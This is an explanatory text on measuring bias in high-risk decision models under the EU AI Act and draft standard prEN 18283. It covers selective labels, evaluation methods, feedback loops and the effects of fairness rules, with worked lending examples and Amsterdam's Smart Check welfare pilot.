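The European Union's AI Act sets rules for testing *high-risk* systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, education and welfare. Article 10 covers the training and testing data used by *providers*, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market. According to *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025), providers must examine the data for possible sources of bias and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Article 10 doesn't prescribe a fairness metric.

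In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act's rules on sensitive data. These rules cover what EU law calls "special categories" of personal data, which include race, religion and health but not sex or age. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to look for bias in exceptional cases. The amendment moves this permission from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a and extends it to providers of other AI systems and models and to *deployers*, the organizations that use AI systems. Lawmakers reasoned that bias can also result from how an organization uses a system.

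The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The organization must protect the data, limit who can see it and record why it was needed. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It also may not give other parties access. Read literally, this last condition would prevent a bank from sending its applicants' racial data to the developer of its lending model, even though the developer has the expertise to measure bias.

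Article 4a doesn't oblige anyone to collect sensitive data. For the newly covered organizations, it states explicitly that the permission creates no duty to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems do have such a duty under Article 10, but the amendment postponed it. According to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, the high-risk rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

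The European Union's amendment also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. If a company turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that its system may not be changed in this way.

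### The draft European standard

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to European standards bodies. A provider that follows an officially recognized standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. Davis and Schmidt object that this hands difficult moral questions to organizations whose expertise is mainly technical. They also doubt that one standard can suit every use of AI, since it may be too vague to help or too rigid.

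The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* explains that the European Commission formally requested it to help providers apply the Act's data rules. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the entry for the November draft from the German standards body DIN, says the standard covers bias in the data and bias from design choices, such as the choice of algorithm.

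The draft doesn't prescribe a metric either. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that the draft acknowledges that the metrics can't all be optimized at once. A provider must identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes sex, race, religion, disability and age. It must then choose and justify a metric for each risk, set its error tolerances before testing, and record all this in a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation. An older ISO/IEC technical report (2021), which European standards bodies have adopted, also lists demographic parity, equalized odds and other metrics separately.

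The choice of metric could determine whether a system passes. The original lender has a 12-point gap in selection rates and no gap in error rates. With a tolerance of 5 points, it would fail on demographic parity and pass on equalized odds. It could justify equalized odds by arguing that repayment is a legitimate reason to treat applicants differently, though a regulator might ask how reliable its repayment records were. Legal definitions of fairness may not settle such an argument. *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026), an abstract on Legal Theory Blog for a study of four EU laws, describes the legal meaning of "fairness" as still unclear.

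Setting tolerances in advance stops a provider from seeing the gap and then declaring it acceptable. The draft also puts the burden of proof on the provider, who must show through tests that the system is acceptable. This matters most for small groups. Suppose a test finds a true positive rate of 80% in each of two groups with 40 repayers each. An ordinary significance test would find no evidence of bias, so the system would pass. But the margin of error for the gap is about 18 points, so the result can't show that the true gap is within a tolerance of 5 points. The provider would have to collect more data or defend a much wider tolerance.

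Outsiders may have little chance to question these choices. Napolitano notes that most providers of high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit can assess their own compliance without an external audit. The draft requires them to test their data and the system's output, but only recommends testing its real-world outcomes. The bias profile goes to the authorities, not the public, so a refused applicant would have had no right to know in advance which metric the provider had chosen or how large a gap it considered acceptable.

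## Measuring bias after a system is deployed

Once a lender is using its model, it knows who applies and what threshold it has set. If it also knows applicants' groups, it can compute selection rates the same day. True outcomes are harder to get, because they arrive late and the lender's own decisions determine which ones it sees. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, conclude that conventional measures of accuracy are unreliable on data from deployed systems.

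Late outcomes can distort a comparison as well as delay it. Of the original lender's borrowers, 80 in group A and 120 in group B will default. If half of group A's defaults and a third of group B's happen in the first year, 93% of group A's borrowers and 91% of group B's will still be in good standing at the end of it. The final repayment rates are 85.7% and 72.7%, so the gap is about 2 points after a year but 13 points once all the outcomes are known.

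An auditor might try to combine the two sources, measuring accuracy on the developer's old records and selection rates in live use. Laufer and colleagues prove that if no two applicants are identical, some rule will always look perfect on this test. The rule approves exactly the people who repaid in the old records and everybody in the new ones. No bank could use it, but it has perfect accuracy on the old records and no disparity in selection rates on the new ones.

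### The applicants the lender refused

*Selective labels* are outcomes that are known only for people who received a certain decision. The original lender approves 560 people in group A and 440 in group B and eventually learns which of them repaid, but it never learns whether the other 1,000 applicants would have repaid.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 480 | 320 |
| Approved and defaulted | 80 | 120 |
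| Refused, outcome unknown | 440 | 560 |
| Positive predictive value | 85.7% | 72.7% |
| Possible base rate | 48% to 92% | 32% to 88% |
| Possible true positive rate | 52% to 100% | 36% to 100% |
| Possible false positive rate | 15% to 100% | 18% to 100% |

The lender can compute the positive predictive values exactly because they depend only on approved applicants. The true positive rate also depends on how many creditworthy people the lender refused, and it has no way of knowing that this number is 120 in group A and 80 in group B. If everyone it refused in group B would have defaulted, it approved all 320 people who would have repaid, and the true positive rate is 100%. If they would all have repaid, it approved only 320 of 880, or 36%.

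The true positive rate could therefore be up to 64 percentage points higher in group A or up to 48 points higher in group B. This lender satisfies equalized odds exactly but has no way to prove it, although it can prove that it fails predictive parity. Live data can thus make a lender look worse on one criterion because the evidence for the other is missing.

The extreme values are implausible, since a lender with any skill refuses more defaulters than repayers. But narrowing the range for that reason means assuming the lender judges group B well, which is what the auditor wants to find out.

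### Approving some people at random

The most direct remedy is to approve a random sample of the people the model would refuse. If the lender does this for 10% of them, it makes 44 extra loans in group A and 56 in group B. On average, 12 and 8 of these borrowers repay. Multiplying by ten gives the missing 120 and 80, and the true positive rate is then 80% in both groups.

The experiment produces 20 repaid loans and 80 defaults. If a default does three times as much harm as a repaid loan does good, as in the earlier comparison of policies, the net loss is 220 units, more than the 200 that all the lender's ordinary loans produce. The estimate is also imprecise, because 8 repayers among 56 borrowers is consistent with a true positive rate of roughly 71% to 92% in group B. The lender could reduce the loss by making smaller loans or running a smaller trial, but a smaller trial would make the estimate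 even less precise.

In other fields, the burden falls on different people. A court would have to release some defendants it considers dangerous, and a welfare office would have to investigate some people it has no reason to suspect.

### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

Sometimes an organization has already run something like this experiment by accident, because its staff differ in how strict they are. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses these differences to compare a model with human decision-makers, in a method called *contraction*.

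Suppose two loan officers are each randomly assigned 1,000 applications. The lenient officer approves 600, of whom 150 default, and the strict one approves 500, of whom 90 default. An analyst uses the model to rank the lenient officer's 600 borrowers by risk and removes the riskiest 100. If 70 of those defaulted, 500 borrowers and 80 defaults remain. At the same approval rate, the model would have had 10 fewer defaults than the strict officer.

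The analyst knows every outcome because everyone on the shortened list received a loan. Contraction can't test a model that would approve more people than the lenient officer did, because some of those people would have no loan outcome to check. It also compares overall failures, so it doesn't measure bias by itself.

Suppose the strict officer treats group B as the original lender does, approving 440 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 320 repay. A lenient officer with a comparable 1,000 applicants approves 720, of whom 360 repay. Each set of 1,000 must then contain at least 360 people who would repay. The most it could contain is 640, if all 280 people the lenient officer refused would have repaid. The strict officer's true positive rate is therefore between 50% and 89%, whereas the strict officer's decisions alone would only place it between 36% and 100%.

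The analyst has to extrapolate to get a single figure. The lenient officer made 280 more loans than the strict officer and had 40 more repaid, or one in seven. If the remaining 280 applicants would repay at the same rate, 400 applicants would repay in total, and the strict officer's true positive rate is 80%. But nothing in the data guarantees that the rate is the same among people whom even the lenient officer refused.

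Arnold, Dobbie and Hull's *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* used this kind of extrapolation in New York City, where bail judges are assigned almost at random. A machine learning algorithm trained without data on race recommended release at a rate 8 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for pretrial misconduct. This disparity accounted for 77% of the total racial gap in its recommendations, and differences in misconduct explained the rest. Their follow-up, *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025), used the same variation between judges to build algorithms that removed the disparity and predicted misconduct more accurately.

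*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a different approach, which assumes a bad outcome for anyone whom several decision-makers would consistently reject. This assumption is dangerous in a test for bias. If every loan officer is prejudiced against the same 80 creditworthy people in group B, the method counts all of them as defaulters, and the measured true positive rate rises to 100%.

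### Trials and ranges

An organization that can't experiment on the people it refuses can still report a range of possible values. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the problem of missing outcomes using his own work for a company that made very small loans. If a model would have refused someone the loan officers had approved, he could check its decision against repayment records. If it would have approved someone they had refused, he had no repayment record to check because no loan had been made.

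The width of the range depends on how many applicants the new model would approve but the original lender refused. Suppose the model would approve 460 applicants in group B, of whom the lender approved 400 and refused 60. If 310 of the 400 repaid, then between 310 and 370 of the 460 would repay, depending on the 60 who were refused, and the model's positive predictive value is between 67% and 80%. A model is therefore harder to evaluate the more it would extend credit to people the current lender refuses.

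D'Amour was commenting on research by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who found that a randomized trial can get around part of the problem. Suppose a bank randomly assigns applicants to loan officers who see a model's advice or to officers who don't. Per 1,000 applicants in group B, officers without the advice approve 320 who would repay, and officers with it approve 340. Random assignment means the two sets of applicants contain about the same number of repayers, so the officers with advice must have wrongly refused about 20 fewer, whatever the total number of repayers.

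The trial shows whether the advice helps group B, but not whether group B's true positive rate now equals group A's. Random assignment makes the two sets of group B applicants alike but not groups A and B, so the unknown numbers of repayers in groups A and B don't cancel out.

### Adjusting a model with incomplete records

Developers often train and adjust new models on the records that an earlier decision-maker produced. Kallus and Zhou (2018) proved in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that, under certain conditions, a model adjusted this way will pass its fairness test and still disadvantage the same group that the earlier decisions did.

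Suppose each group has 400 people who would repay, with 100 in each of the score bands 50–59, 60–69, 70–79 and 80–89. An earlier lender approved people in group A who scored at least 50, but required at least 70 from group B. Its records therefore contain all 400 people who would repay in group A, but only the 200 with the highest scores in group B. A new lender wants to approve half of the people who would repay in each group.

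| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers in the records | 400 | 200 |
| Threshold that approves half of them | 70 | 80 |
| True positive rate in the records | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate among all applicants | 50% | 25% |

A single threshold of 70 would have approved half of all repayers in each group. Measured from the records, its true positive rate would have been 50% for group A and 100% for group B, so a developer would have wrongly concluded that it favored group B and adjusted it. Kallus and Zhou describe the cause as a difference in the benefit of the doubt, which the earlier lender gave to group A's weaker applicants but not to group B's.

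They also tested the effect on records of New York City's stop-and-frisk program, in which police stopped and searched pedestrians. They trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon and adjusted it so that it would target 11% of innocent people in every racial group in the records. They then estimated that, across the city's whole population, it would target 11% of innocent white people, 14% of Black people, 15% of Black Hispanic people and 20% of white Hispanic people.

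To make this estimate, Kallus and Zhou gave more weight to people from precincts and racial groups that were underrepresented in the stops. They assumed that, within each precinct and racial group, the people the police stopped were like everyone else. That is hard to believe because the model's inputs included the officers' reasons for suspicion, so the figures illustrate the direction of the problem better than its size.

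Weighting works best when the data include everyone who applied. If an earlier lender approved a quarter of the applicants with certain characteristics, each approved person counts as four. But a lender with a strict cutoff approves no one below it, and weighting cannot make up for people who are absent from the data. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues for this reason that standard corrections are often unsuitable when human judgment decides whose outcome is known.

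Weighting also assumes that the earlier decisions depended only on recorded facts. But a judge may have noticed something in court that isn't in the file, and *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such private information makes evaluations misleading. Recent theory still needs these assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact results by assuming that the recorded facts explain the selection and that everyone had some chance of being selected. When decision-makers may have used unrecorded information, it gives only ranges.

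### When the decision changes the outcome

Some decisions change the outcome being predicted. A hospital treats a patient it flags as likely to have a stroke, and a court that detains a defendant prevents most of the crimes the defendant might have committed. If the prediction was right and the response prevented the outcome, the prediction will look wrong in the records.

Suppose a hospital flags 100 patients in each group, and without treatment 60 in each would have a stroke. Treatment prevents half of these strokes in group A but only a quarter in group B, whose members have more trouble getting to appointments. The records then show 30 strokes in group A and 45 in group B. The model seems to raise more false alarms in group A, but it was equally accurate for both groups, and the inequality is in the treatment.

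Acting on a prediction can also make it look more accurate than it was. A bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. If some borrowers default because of the higher rate, their defaults will seem to confirm the bank's prediction.

The true outcome in these fields must therefore be defined under a specific decision, such as whether an applicant would repay if the lender made the loan. A court wants to know whether a defendant would offend if released, and a hospital whether a patient would have a stroke if untreated. Statisticians write Y(d) for what would happen to a person under decision d. Each person receives only one decision, so the auditor sees at most one of these outcomes. Auditors should at least avoid recording a detained defendant as someone who "did not reoffend", since that makes every detention look like a false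 positive.

### When decisions become training data

A lender usually retrains its model as new repayment records arrive. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, says the most common practice is to update the model using only data from accepted applicants.

Updating a lending model with approved borrowers' repayment records corrects some mistakes and preserves others. If the model overestimates how likely a neighborhood's applicants are to repay, the lender approves them, sees the defaults and can correct the model. But if the model underestimates them, the lender rejects them and gets no evidence of the error. A group whose scores start too low can therefore keep those scores indefinitely, without any measure based on approved borrowers revealing the problem.

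Policing has a similar problem, because officers mostly record crime where they patrol. Suppose two neighborhoods have the same amount of crime, but past records show 51 offenses in one and 49 in the other. Each day the police send a patrol to the neighborhood with more recorded crime, and the patrol finds one offense. After 100 days, the records show 151 and 49. Kallus and Zhou cite a study by Lum and Isaac (2016), which found that a predictive policing algorithm trained on Oakland's drug records would perpetuate unequal enforcement. Kallus and Zhou also describe a remedy from Ensign and colleagues (2017), which discards some of the arrests from heavily patrolled areas so that extra patrols don't make crime there look higher, but which can't help with a neighborhood that the police never visit.

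### How a fairness rule can lower credit scores

Even a lender with perfect information about today's applicants may not know how its policy will affect them later. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modeled what happens to a group's credit scores after one round of lending. In their simulation, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. For a person whose chance of repaying is p, a loan raises the expected score only if

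p × 75 > (1 − p) × 150,

which means p must be above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan is more cautious, lending only when p is above 80%. Left alone, it makes only loans that are expected to help the borrower's score, though it also refuses some that would.

Suppose the disadvantaged group has 1,000 members. Of these, 100 have an 85% chance of repaying, 200 have a 70% chance and 300 have a 55% chance. The rest have lower chances and never get loans.

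| Who gets a loan | Loans | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|---|
| Those with an 85% chance | 100 | +4.1 |
| Those with at least a 70% chance | 300 | +5.6 |
| Those with at least a 55% chance | 600 | −2.3 |

If demographic parity requires the bank to approve 30% of the disadvantaged group, the group gains more than it would from a bank that only maximized profit, but at 60% it ends up worse off than if nobody had received a loan. The higher rate is more likely when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank then loses less by making too many loans to that group than by cutting back on profitable loans to the other group.

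Liu and colleagues ran the simulation on the 2003 US credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Equal opportunity had about the same effect as maximizing profit. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank was so cautious that neither rule led it to lend too much.

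Liu and colleagues found cases in which equal opportunity harms a group and demographic parity helps it, and others in which equal opportunity gives the disadvantaged group fewer loans than a profit-maximizing bank would. Fairness rules are more likely to help if the bank underestimates the group's creditworthiness, since it is then lending the group too little.

The gain of 75 points and the loss of 150 are assumptions, and the model covers one round of loans in which a refusal leaves the applicant no worse off. It proves that a fairness rule can harm the group it is meant to help, but not that this usually happens. Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank able to predict these effects well could aim directly at raising the group's scores, while limiting how much profit it loses.

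### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's model for predicting which welfare applications needed investigation is an unusually well-documented case of a bias measure changing between testing and live use. The city trained the model, called Smart Check, on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not sex, nationality or age. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the tests. Because of data protection law, the city ran the journalists' analyses itself and gave them only totals. It couldn't reproduce all of its own earlier results exactly.

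Before launch, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then checked the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The results for the original model depended on the measure. "Positive" here means the model flagged someone for investigation.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
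| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures were worse for non-Dutch applicants, and the last was worse for Dutch applicants. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data warranted investigation, so some conflict between the measures was unavoidable.

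The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is more practical too, because it requires outcomes only for people the model flags. To calculate a false positive rate, the city would also need to know which unflagged applicants had nothing wrong with their applications.

On that measure, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city also tested its caseworkers and found that they instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

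To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had warranted investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. Afterward, the two groups had almost the same share of wrongly flagged applicants, but the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the difference between full-time parents and other applicants. The theorems rule out equalizing all the measures, but a more accurate model could have narrowed several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed.

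The live pilot ran from June to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Both gaps had reversed since the first test. Assuming 800 men and 800 women, chance could easily explain the difference between the sexes if the rates were 10% for men and 12.2% for women, but less easily if they were 20% and 24.4%.

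The model also flagged more people than the city had intended, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. This was partly because over half of the training cases had warranted investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of investigations. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

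The two accounts disagree about whether the pilot could have tested if the model was fairer than the caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left the city with nothing to compare the model with.

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm that contained "enormous bias". The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another year of testing, but conceded that the city could not be certain the model wasn't discriminating. A council of welfare recipients and advocates had opposed the experiment from the start, calling it disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

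The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on outside consultants. It went back to using caseworkers, whose decisions it had found in its own tests to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. It has promised a report on those biases but has postponed it several times.
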